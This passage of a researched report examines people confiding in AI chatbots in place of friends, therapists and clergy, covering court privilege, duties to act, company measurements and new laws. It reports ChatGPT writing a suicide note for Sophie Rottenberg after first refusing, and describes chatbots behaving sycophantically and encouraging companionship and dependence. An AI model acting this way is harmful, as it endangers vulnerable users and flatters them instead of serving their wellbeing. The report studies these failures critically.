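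Some believers disagree. Erricka Bridgeford, who runs a mediation centre in Baltimore, argues that God already heals people through doctors, therapists and journals, so AI can also do good if people use it that way. If she is right, believers have no religious reason to avoid telling a chatbot about their grief, though they may have reasons to tell their pastor too.

Marcos Cruz, a 17-year-old who helps lead a Catholic youth group, writes from experience in *U.S. Catholic* that a chatbot is never irritable or too busy when someone lies awake wondering whether God exists, and that it sometimes helps. But he fears that his generation is "mistaking the doorway for the room". He thinks a chatbot could complement a congregation but worries that it will replace one.

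### Chatbots rarely suggest a pastor

A chatbot could suggest that people talk to clergy, much as Limbic Access sends people to NHS therapists, but general chatbots apparently seldom do. CEFE-AI, a consortium of four religious universities, tested language models on 150 questions about matters such as grief, marriage and addiction. David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, told Axios that the models encouraged people to talk to parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not to a pastor, rabbi or imam (*AI stumbles on questions of faith*, 2026).

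The models also brought up religion less than Americans expected. The researchers asked 1,125 adults whether religion should appear in answers to such questions.

| Subject | People expected religion in the answer | AI models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

If chatbots keep recommending therapists and not clergy, some people may turn from clergy to therapists. For example, a widower who would otherwise have called his minister might ask ChatGPT how to get through his first Christmas alone, and it might suggest a grief counsellor. The minister would lose a visit, but the chatbot would still have sent the widower to a person. Surveys that group all human help together wouldn't show this change.

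More mentions of religion wouldn't always be better. An atheist who has just lost her husband may be offended if a chatbot suggests a priest. The researchers accept this and want models to recognise when religious help is relevant without assuming the user wants it. They also found in tests that models favoured some faiths over others when asked about conversion, which is a reason to be careful about having chatbots recommend congregations.

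AI could affect the supply of pastoral care as well as the demand for it. Barna's *New Research* reports that only 13% of American Protestant pastors don't use AI in their ministry. Half use it to brainstorm, about a third use it for discussion questions or administrative work, and 24% use it to write or edit sermons. Administration and event planning take up much of a pastor's week. If AI halves the time a pastor spends on emails, she could spend the hours saved on hospital visits or on more events, but Barna's figures don't show how pastors use the time they save.

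### What a study of visits to clergy would need

To find out whether AI is drawing people away from clergy, researchers would have to survey the same people several times, starting before some of them confide in AI. They would also have to include people who never do, because religious attendance is falling anyway. If attendance fell, for example, from 40% to 36% among people who started confiding in chatbots and from 40% to 38% among similar people who didn't, AI could account for at most the extra two percentage points.

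Researchers would also need to measure attendance, confession and private conversations separately, since a woman might go to Mass every Sunday but no longer tell her priest about her drinking. Priests could help by counting how many people come to confession each week, without recording names or sins.

Religious holidays could also mislead researchers. OpenAI found that requests about Christianity rise around Easter, and those about Islam around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha. Attendance rises then too. A study comparing chatbot use and attendance month by month might find that they rise together and conclude that AI brings people to worship, when the holidays caused both increases. Asking people at the same time each year would avoid this.

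The sample would have to be very large, because most people rarely talk to clergy about a personal problem. If one adult in 20 does so in a given year, Barna's sample of 1,514 adults would include only about 75 of them. To have a good chance of detecting a one-fifth drop among people who confide in AI, from 5% to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 of those people and a comparison group of the same size.

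A group of churches could run a cheaper and stronger test. They could pick half of their congregations at random and give those members a chatbot that answers questions about scripture and offers to arrange a private talk with the pastor. Pastors in every congregation would then count the members who came to them with a personal trouble, to show whether the chatbot raised or lowered that number. The result would apply only to chatbots that make such an offer, but churches could adopt one without waiting for OpenAI to change ChatGPT.

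## What do friends, therapists and clergy provide that an AI confidant does not?

Human carers do more than listen. A therapist can usually keep a client's secrets out of court, and parents who learn that their daughter is suicidal can stay with her overnight. General chatbots can do little of this. No single human carer does all of it either. For example, conversations with a friend are no more legally confidential than conversations with ChatGPT.

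### Secrets in court

American courts can demand almost any relevant evidence, including a diary or a friend's account of a conversation. Privilege is a narrow exception that lets people keep certain conversations out of court, even when they would help settle the case. It covers much of what people tell their lawyers and therapists, and what they confess to clergy. The law professor Ira Robbins explains in *Against an AI Privilege* that courts recognise a privilege only when a valuable human relationship depends on secrecy. The Supreme Court recognised one for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) because nearly every state already had such a rule and clinicians agreed that treatment requires confidentiality.

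| | Friend | Therapist | Clergy | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an American court usually demand the conversation? | Yes | No | Not a confession | Yes |
| Must the listener act on danger? | Generally not | Often, if the danger is serious | Varies by state and faith | Mostly up to the company |
| Who can punish bad conduct? | Nobody, usually | A licensing board or a court | A religious body or a court | A court or regulator, through the company |

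A Washington Post review found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*). In one case, a teenager identified as R.K.C. had sued social media companies over harm to his mental health, and the companies' lawyers put his conversations with ChatGPT on the public record. In one conversation, he asked what his father had meant by a remark about money and happiness. A therapist's notes might not have stayed private either, because courts often let defendants see them when someone sues over psychological harm.

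Twelve cases is a minimum, since police and lawyers don't present everything they find. Still, most of what people tell ChatGPT will never reach a court. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI gave data from more than 80 accounts to government agencies and police, a tiny number for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

When a conversation does come out, though, the log is much better evidence than a friend's account, because a friend might refuse to talk or forget the exact words. According to the defence lawyer Michael Price, most people unlock their phones when an officer asks, so police often get the log without a warrant. A Missouri student suspected of damaging 17 cars agreed to a search, and officers found that he had asked ChatGPT how much trouble he was in at about 3:47 a.m. on the night of the damage. He later pleaded guilty.

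The first American rulings on whether chatbot conversations can be privileged came in February 2026, and they concerned legal advice. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing a fraud investigation, had asked Claude about possible defences and shared the results with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could have roughly 31 documents from these exchanges, according to Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged*. He reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer, and that Heppner couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality because Claude's privacy policy allowed Anthropic to collect and disclose what users typed (National Law Review). The reasoning about the privacy policy would apply equally to someone who told Claude about a panic attack.

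Other courts have been more protective. In the same month, a federal judge in Michigan shielded the ChatGPT queries of someone representing themselves in a lawsuit, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that a Texas court expressly rejected Rakoff's reasoning in June. But both courts relied on a rule that protects material people prepare for a lawsuit. That rule wouldn't help a father who told ChatGPT about his drinking a year before a custody dispute.

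People can also lose some privacy through lawsuits that don't involve them. In January 2026, a federal court upheld an order that OpenAI give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs to news organisations and others suing it over copyright (National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026)). Mondaq reports that the judge held that users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose phone calls are wiretapped, because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI.

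### Should talking to an AI be privileged?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argues that conversations with AI deserve the same protection as conversations with a doctor or lawyer. The protection would benefit OpenAI, since users might tell ChatGPT more and courts could demand fewer of its records, but he could still be right.

Arizona's House of Representatives voted 53 to 4 for such a rule in February 2026. The bill would have made a conversation with an AI privileged if the same conversation with a human professional would have been (Arizona State Senate, 2026, *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410*). Its sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, argued that people get the best medical and legal advice only if they can speak frankly, including about what they have done wrong (Sievers, 2026, *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace*). A Senate committee held the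 bill in March, and it died in June (BillTrack50, 2026).

Robbins thinks legal privilege should protect relationships, not functions. He points out that nobody proposes a privilege for calculators, though they do some of an accountant's work. He also worries that if chatbot conversations were privileged, companies would market chatbots as a "confidential therapist" and discourage people from seeking human care. He prefers laws that limit how long companies keep sensitive conversations and how they use them, with a narrow exception for emergencies.

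Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, reply that the law can already protect some conversations with people who aren't lawyers, such as what a client says to an interpreter to get help from a lawyer. They argue that some conversations with chatbots should qualify too, especially when public defenders are too overworked to give clients the help they need. If courts extended this reasoning to therapy, it might protect a woman who uses ChatGPT to prepare for a session with her therapist, but not one who uses it instead of a therapist.

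Engineers could provide some protection without a new law. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* notes that a company generally can't hand over what it can't read, and that some systems can process a conversation without letting the company see it. But a company that can't read conversations also can't notice that a user is planning to kill someone. A therapist can both keep a patient's secret and judge when the danger is great enough to reveal it.

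### A duty to act

Therapists' promises of secrecy have limits. In Arizona, the legal privilege doesn't apply if a client's condition shows a clear and imminent danger to the client or to others. Many states also require therapists to warn or protect people whom their clients threaten. This duty comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case in which a student told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. Nobody warned her, and he later killed her.

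Therapists also have to look for danger. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, describes a duty of care that continues after a session ends, with repeated risk assessments, safety plans and more intensive help if the client needs it. A general chatbot can suggest a safety plan, but it can't check whether the user followed it.

AI companies do sometimes act on what users tell their chatbots. OpenAI scans conversations for signs of danger, and its reviewers report users to the police if they see "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In May 2026 the FBI passed one of these reports to police in Florida. It was about a man who had been telling ChatGPT since March that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend, and who was also sending her threatening messages. He pleaded guilty in August.

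But OpenAI had earlier banned the account of the alleged killer in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, without telling the police. Altman later apologised. Therapists misjudge danger too, but their profession and the courts set the standard they must meet, whereas OpenAI largely set its own. Its rule for calling the police covers harm to others but not suicide.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts before she died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) tells her story using interviews and nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations.

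Rottenberg became anxious and slept badly in the autumn of 2024, after a break from work, and moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. She had unusually good support. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself, and her parents helped her find a therapist and doctors. But her parents, her therapist and her best friend did not know that she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and discovered that she had been confiding in ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry.

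When Rottenberg told ChatGPT that she was having suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her six steps. It suggested that she see a therapist, write down the numbers of people she trusted and contact 988, the American crisis line. Much of this was sensible, but she already had a therapist and wasn't telling them about these thoughts. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the conversations for NPR, says ChatGPT should have explored why. It also didn't assess how likely she was to attempt suicide. It refused at first to write a suicide note, but later wrote one.

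Whiteside says a therapist who knew about the suicidal thoughts would have discussed them before anything else. She would have asked when they first came that day and what had happened just before. ChatGPT mostly answered the question it was asked, whether about sleep medication or a morning routine.

The case shows that a person can confide in an AI that can't act on what she tells it. Four people who loved or treated Rottenberg would almost certainly have acted if they had known what was in her ChatGPT logs. Nobody at OpenAI told them, and ChatGPT failed to persuade her to tell them herself.

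Rottenberg's case doesn't establish that she would have confided in other people if ChatGPT hadn't existed. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that more of her distress would have spilled over into her relationships, and that she "might be alive today". That is plausible, because people who badly need to talk may find another outlet if they lose one. But people hid suicidal plans long before chatbots. *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025) describes a note its writer wrote decades ago, at 25, telling her parents that she had kept her plans from them "on purpose". She survived, and they never had reason to read it. Rottenberg was deeply ashamed of falling apart, according to her mother. Without ChatGPT, she might have told her best friend in January, or she might have told nobody and never received even the advice to call a crisis line.

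One case also can't show how often this happens. Good outcomes are harder to find, because a family may search a laptop after a death, but nobody has a reason to look when a chatbot persuades someone to ring a sister and that person recovers. NPR calculates from OpenAI's figures that more than 1.3 million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that show signs of suicidal planning or intent, but nobody knows how many of them go on to tell a person. The case is also nearly two years old, and OpenAI says it has since strengthened ChatGPT's responses.

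### Who answers for bad advice?

Therapists can lose their licence for giving reckless advice, but chatbots are unlicensed, so anyone harmed by one has to pursue the company behind it. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* (2026)). Illinois, Nevada and Utah have passed laws restricting the use of AI in therapy, according to Psychiatric Times' *The Current Legal and Research Status on AI and Psychotherapy* (2025).

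But professional accountability is weaker in practice than it sounds. A licensing board usually acts only after someone complains, and few therapists record their sessions, so a complaint may rest on one person's word against another's. Whiteside could judge ChatGPT's replies to Rottenberg because the log preserved them, but there is no similar record of what Rottenberg's therapist asked or failed to ask. In this respect, chatbots could be easier to hold to account than people, provided someone independent can read the logs.

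### Will it disagree?

Therapists sometimes have to challenge clients' distorted beliefs and help them tolerate the discomfort. Chatbots tend to agree with their users instead, which researchers call sycophancy. Grohol cites research suggesting that this tendency is strongest when users sound confident or emotionally invested. A chatbot may therefore agree with a man who is certain that his colleagues are plotting against him, when he most needs someone to question that belief.

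In *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Cohen, a therapist, argues that chatbots lack the "uniquely human" ability to challenge destructive patterns. That claim is too strong, because Dartmouth's Therabot was trained to help people question unhelpful thoughts, and users can ask ordinary chatbots to be blunt. Cohen also argues that chatbots are eroding her clients' capacity for conflict and discomfort. She could be right, but she offers clinical experience rather than measurements, and people who already found conflict hard may be the ones who like chatbots.

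AI confidants seem to respond differently to users who ask for criticism. WBUR's *Our mental health in the hands of AI* describes Abhigna Yerabati, a 25-year-old in Indiana who created a ChatGPT therapist called Bhumi. According to Michael Alcee, a psychologist on the programme, she told it to be "brutally honest", which he considered an important safeguard.

But a person has to know to ask, and someone who is convinced that she is worthless is unlikely to ask for the case against that belief. Reiley says that a good therapist would have asked her daughter what she had done to deserve "such a harsh sentence". Clients pay therapists in large part to think of such questions for them.

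Friends are less reliable about pushing back. Some will warn a friend about a bad boyfriend, but others will co-ruminate and agree with every complaint. A chatbot with good instructions might well push back more than friends who do that.

### Practical help, belonging and being needed

ChatGPT gave Rottenberg a good deal of practical help, such as editing her job applications and finding recipes. AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf, may soon do more of this work, such as following up with a clinic about an appointment. But her parents gave her a home and went in to hug her on bad mornings, which no chatbot can do and a therapist normally can't either. That kind of help comes mostly from family, friends and congregations.

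Congregations can also offer people somewhere to belong. If a widower tells his rabbi that he dreads Friday evenings, the rabbi can find a family to invite him to dinner. A chatbot could advise him to join a group, but it can't host him or ask a family to. Such company may matter for physical health as well as mood. Grohol cites a meta-analysis of 70 studies in which social isolation, loneliness and living alone were each associated with a 26% to 32% higher likelihood of dying early. Illness can also leave people isolated, so isolation doesn't cause all of that increase.

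Friends also need support themselves. A woman who tells a friend about her miscarriage may find that the friend had one and never mentioned it, and they can then look after each other. The Canadian researchers who paired students with strangers suggested that giving support is part of what eases loneliness. A chatbot has no troubles of its own for the user to help with.

Many people choose a chatbot because they don't want to burden anyone. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that Americans feel they can't turn to each other because they would be a burden. Confiding in a chatbot does spare friends that burden, but those friends also miss out on knowing that someone trusted them.

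### Could human care wither?

Substitution could also harm people other than the person confiding, by weakening the habits and institutions that everyone relies on when in trouble. The argument is that if fewer people confide in their friends, those friends will get less practice at caring and respond worse when someone does confide in them. Therapists and clergy would hear less and so notice fewer crises. Eventually, support services would lose clients and congregations would lose members, along with the money and volunteers that keep both going. Each loss would make chatbots look better by comparison, so more people would confide in them instead.

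Critics of AI confidants have made parts of this argument, though each step has less evidence than the one before. Grohol warns that chatbots "may cultivate the very isolation they seek to relieve", and Robbins fears that a legal privilege would steer people away from human care.

Some people very likely confide in AI instead of a person, though nobody knows how many. The claim that friends will then get worse at caring is conjecture. The nearest evidence is that the Canadian students expressed far less empathy to a chatbot than to each other. An hour with a chatbot therefore probably gives people less practice at caring than an hour with a friend, but nobody has shown that their skill declines as a result. There is better evidence that confiding brings people closer, so friends who hear fewer confidences probably lose some closeness even if they listen just as well.

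Crises would be missed if people in danger told a chatbot what they would otherwise have told a therapist or pastor. Clergy may be especially important here, because some people with severe mental disorders have sought help from no one else. But if people who confide in a chatbot would otherwise have told no one, no human would have noticed anyway. No study has counted the crises missed because someone told a chatbot instead of a person.

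The last step, in which services lose support, looks unlikely for therapy in the near future because so many people are still waiting for it. The greater risk is that a government or insurer buys a chatbot instead of hiring therapists, which could happen even with a long waiting list. Congregations are more exposed because they have no waiting list and depend on attendance and donations. But they were losing members long before chatbots, so it would be hard to tell how much AI had contributed to the decline.

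### The carers people actually have

Defenders of AI confidants can answer that all of this compares chatbots with an ideal. Many people can't get a therapist, and Yerabati says she can't afford one. From the end of October 2024 until March, she talked to Bhumi for 540 hours, around four hours a day, and she credits it with her recovery. She says she would keep using it alongside therapy even with unlimited money, because a therapist offers an hour or two at a time and she may feel low at two in the morning.

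Human carers can also do harm. Some people confide in a parent who mocks them or a guru who blames their troubles on karma, and clergy privilege doesn't help someone whose priest abused them. For these people, a chatbot that only responds kindly and is available could be an improvement.

A therapist's duty to act can keep people silent. The Elon respondent who feared forced hospital treatment told a chatbot, but not a therapist, about having suicidal thoughts. The respondent might not have told the chatbot either if it could have sent someone to the hospital.

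Grohol accepts much of this. He cites a national study that found only 18.5% of American psychiatrists could take new patients, and he thinks the relief people get from chatbots is real. But he insists that AI can't replace human help in a crisis, however good its replies are. Robbins adds that if people turn to AI because they can't get care, the lack of care is the problem to fix. Neither point gives Yerabati someone to talk to at two in the morning, because hiring more therapists takes years and most of them wouldn't be available at that hour.

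Yerabati's story, like Rottenberg's, is weaker evidence than it seems, and for the same reasons. She might have recovered anyway, and we heard from her because she was happy to talk about it. Rottenberg's case also doesn't fit the usual defence of AI confidants. She had a therapist, attentive parents and an expert on depression in the house, so cost and neglect can't explain her silence, though shame probably can. This suggests that making human care cheaper and kinder would help many people but still leave some unwilling to use it.

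Alcee thinks people should use both chatbots and therapists. A client he calls Beth had agonised over whether her boyfriend was right for her. She tried another therapist and then Claude before seeing Alcee, who found that Claude had approached her problem much as he did. Other clients bring him ChatGPT's advice about things like an argument with a sister, and he can tell them if the advice is bad. He hopes chatbots will make people curious about therapy. That seems most likely for people who can get a therapist, and many who rely on chatbots can't.

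AI systems could take over some of the human role by connecting users with people who can help. Some chatbots refer people to therapy, and ChatGPT now has an optional feature that can alert someone the user has chosen if the user seems at risk of suicide. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, calls the feature "a small step in the right direction", but she would prefer a trained person to join the conversation. Users can also avoid the alerts by opening another account.

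But the more readily a chatbot alerts others, the less some people will tell it. Someone who confides in ChatGPT because it can't call a hospital may move to an app that still can't, or go back to telling nobody. Therapists have faced this problem for decades and usually handle it by explaining at the first session what they would have to report. Chatbot users mostly have to find this out from the terms of service, which few of them read, as Grohol points out.

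## What do AI companies and lawmakers measure and require now?

AI companies mostly measure how their chatbots reply to people who seem distressed or attached. OpenAI and Anthropic have also estimated how many of their users or conversations show signs of attachment. California and New York require companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services and, in many cases, to remind users that they are talking to a machine. None of this shows whether users still confide in friends, therapists or clergy.

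### How OpenAI counts emotional reliance

OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before a month-long trial in which 981 people used the chatbot daily, according to The New York Times. One of the researchers compared the work to "going into the darkness".

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) defines emotional reliance. The cases it considers concerning include "exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships", or at the expense of the user's well-being or obligations. By this definition, a man who tells ChatGPT about his divorce might be over-reliant if he has stopped answering his brother's calls, but not if he also talks to his brother.

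That definition is sensible and comes close to describing substitution. But OpenAI applies it to chats, so the company learns about the brother only if the man mentions him.

In October 2025 the company published estimates for three kinds of sensitive conversation.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
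| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

NPR's figure of 1.3 million people a week came from the 0.15% in the second row. The share for attachment is also 0.15%, or about the same number of people, some of whom will be in both groups.

OpenAI's attachment figure is far below the 20% of American chatbot users who told Pew they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI looked for possibly unhealthy attachment in a single week, while Pew asked about any use for support or advice. Most people who confide in ChatGPT are presumably never included in OpenAI's count.

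### How false alarms distort the count

No one could read the chats of hundreds of millions of people, so companies use a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories. Staff and outside experts define the categories, and the classifier, often a language model, labels each conversation or message accordingly. Researchers then check a sample of the labels against human judgements.

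Even a very accurate classifier can badly miscount something rare. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users are over-reliant, and the classifier correctly flags 90% of them, which is 135 people. The total number flagged then depends mostly on how often it wrongly flags the other 99,850.

| Share of ordinary users wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Reported rate | Share of flags that are wrong |
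|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 135 | 0 | 0.14% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 135 | 100 | 0.23% | 43% |
| 1% | 135 | 999 | 1.13% | 88% |

In the last row, the classifier correctly labels 99% of ordinary users, but its estimate of how common over-reliance is remains more than seven times the true rate.

False alarms can also distort trends. If engineers halved the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, the number of flagged users would fall from 235 to 185. Over-reliance would appear to have dropped by about a fifth, even though users' behavior had not changed.

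OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a good test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that its estimates may change substantially and that later ones may not be comparable. But it didn't publish a false alarm rate for its 0.15% estimate, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is error. The true share could also be higher, because someone who has dropped all her friends may never write anything to ChatGPT that sounds like attachment.

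### Scoring the replies

OpenAI also measures ChatGPT's replies, which it can change directly. It reported that an update in October 2025 cut unsatisfactory replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80% in real conversations. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of satisfactory replies rose from 50% to 97%.

In one of OpenAI's examples of a satisfactory response, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it wants to add to what people give them rather than replace it, and tells them they deserve connection with others too. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. This is a good question that a therapist might ask, but it also invites the user to keep talking to ChatGPT.

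A score of 97% means that the replies matched OpenAI's definition, but not necessarily that they were good for the user. When clinicians judged whether replies on sensitive subjects were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Random answers to such yes-or-no questions would agree half the time. The clinicians did find that the newer model gave emotionally reliant users 42% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o, so the improvement was probably real.

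Since then, OpenAI has included emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for new models. A language model grades the replies, and the score is the share that don't break OpenAI's policy on unhealthy attachment. The tests are deliberately hard, and many use long conversations in which an earlier model has already given bad replies, so a score of 95% doesn't mean 5% of ordinary replies break the policy.

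Test results can conflict with results from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the Thinking version scored slightly worse than its predecessor on the emotional reliance test (0.785 against 0.812) but did better in early trials with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the trial result. The Instant version appeared to do slightly worse on both, but OpenAI had little confidence in its trial result because bad replies are so rare that a small trial catches very few.

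By 2026 OpenAI had also begun testing models on simulated users, who respond to the chatbot and try to draw it into bad behaviour. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the new default model for paying users gave acceptable replies to emotionally reliant simulated users 96.1% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI treats the two as comparable because the difference wasn't statistically significant.

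Small differences in a score per reply can matter in a long conversation, though. If each reply failed independently, a conversation with 20 replies would contain at least one bad reply 55% of the time at the new model's rate and 20% at the old model's. These figures only illustrate how errors add up, because real failures probably cluster in a few conversations and real users are seldom as difficult as the simulated ones.

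The new model also scored significantly lower on simulated conversations about self-harm, at 90.1%, down from 96.7%. OpenAI still released the model because it had seen no increase in bad replies during trials with real users. The company said it would investigate why the simulated and real-user results differed.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of emotional reliance among teenagers, and two smaller GPT-6 models did about as well as their predecessors in tests with simulated users. OpenAI trains its models not to present themselves to teenagers as a substitute for real-world relationships. The models also aren't supposed to encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age.

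OpenAI also tests models in a way that is closer to ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and ran a classifier on the results. OpenAI predicted that unacceptable replies on mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). This method can estimate rare failures without exposing anyone to them. But because users never see the rewritten replies, it can't show whether a better reply would have led anyone to phone a friend.

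Outside researchers have built tests too. INTIMA, a benchmark that researchers at the AI company Hugging Face published in 2025, has 368 prompts like those people write to AI companions. It scores whether each reply encourages companionship, keeps a boundary or does neither. All the models the researchers tested encouraged companionship much more often than they kept boundaries. Those models are now old, and a warm reply to a lonely person isn't necessarily bad, so the result is better evidence of how chatbots tended to talk than of harm.

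### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used the company's chatbot, Claude, to search about 4.5 million conversations for those in which people sought advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic roleplay for emotional reasons. These made up 2.9% of all conversations, with companionship and roleplay together accounting for less than 0.5% of all conversations.

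The 2.9% figure is a share of conversations, so the share of users who confide in Claude could be higher. If 100 people each had 34 conversations in a month and each used one of them to talk about a troubled marriage, 2.9% of the conversations would be personal, but all 100 people would have confided in Claude.

The study supports the idea that people drift into confiding. In longer conversations, coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship the user hadn't sought. People also tended to sound slightly more positive by the end. Anthropic points out that this could be because people describe their problem first and then discuss it more calmly. The study didn't follow any users over time.

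A later study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), found that people asked for personal guidance in about 6% of conversations in March and April 2026, meaning they wanted to know what they should do in their own lives. The earlier study used a different definition, so the two studies don't show that confiding doubled.

Another automated classifier judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These higher rates are worrying because people have traditionally taken both subjects to friends and clergy. In some conversations, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, which a friend might also do, though a friend has often met the partner.

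Anthropic used these results to train its next models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was about half as sycophantic about relationships as its predecessor on a difficult test. Other things also changed between the models, so Anthropic doesn't claim the training caused all of the improvement.

### When users hand over their judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the most ambitious of these studies, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for harm to users' own judgement, which it calls disempowerment. A disempowered user ends up with less accurate beliefs, adopts values that aren't really their own, or acts against the values they hold. For example, a woman might ask whether her boyfriend is manipulative, accept Claude's confident yes, and send him a message that Claude wrote.

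The conversations came from one week in December 2025. After a filter removed purely technical ones, such as coding help, Claude Opus 4.5 rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe". It rated the potential for harm because the researchers couldn't see what happened to people afterwards. It also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely.

| What the classifier looked for | Severe cases |
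|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions at odds with the user's values | 1 in 6,000 |
| User in a vulnerable state | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment to Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependence on Claude for daily life | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating Claude as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe attachment, such as treating Claude as a romantic partner, therefore appeared in about 0.08% of conversations. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.15% of users or 0.03% of messages, because each company chose its own definition and counted a different thing. Many programmers also use Claude, and their coding sessions add to the total number of conversations, which lowers the share of every other use.

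Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of potential disempowerment. In a small number of conversations, users said they had acted on what Claude told them. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted and regretted it immediately, with one writing that "it wasn't me". They described damage that included broken relationships. In the experiment on difficult conversations, preparing with an AI made people more likely to have them, but these cases show that having the conversation doesn't always improve things.

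Anthropic found that users rated potentially disempowering conversations more highly than others. Ratings fell below average when people seemed to have acted against their own values, but not when they had come to believe something false and acted on it. A company that relied on users' ratings could therefore conclude that its chatbot was helping people it was misleading. Anthropic also found that potential disempowerment became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, so these findings may not apply to users in general.

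Anthropic also admits that its safeguards mostly examine one exchange at a time, so they can miss a pattern that builds over weeks. OpenAI has a partial remedy, a system that carries warning signs from one conversation into the next, but when OpenAI described it, the system focused on self-harm and harm to others. Withdrawal from friends develops more slowly than most crises, so a similar system for attachment might be more useful than another test of single replies.

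### What the laws require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was among the first laws written specifically for companion chatbots. It defines them as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which is broad enough that it might cover some general assistants as well as Replika. Its main requirements are:

- The company must state that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human.
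- It must have a published protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts, which includes referring users to a crisis service.
- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

People whom a violation injures can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

From July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. This will be useful because the public will see numbers that companies have mostly kept private. But the law doesn't require companies to find out whether anyone called, and a high count could mean either that many users are in danger or that the chatbot gives out a hotline number whenever somebody mentions feeling low.

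New York's law took effect in November 2025. It also requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts, but its reminders apply to adults as well as children. At the start of a conversation, companies must tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, though they needn't do this more than once a day. They must repeat the reminder every three hours if the conversation continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

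A 2025 Illinois law bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists can use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but they can't let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The law exempts religious counselling and peer support. It protects people from products presented as therapists, but it probably has little effect when someone starts telling a general assistant about his depression.

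In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, Snap and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of AI companions on children and teenagers. This inquiry goes further than the two states' companion laws because it covers effects on users, not only notices and protocols. But it is limited to young people and doesn't itself require companies to start measuring anything.

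### Do reminders, referrals and alerts work?

The case for telling people that a chatbot isn't human is strongest when they don't know. Most people who confide in ChatGPT are aware that it isn't human, and some like it partly for that reason.

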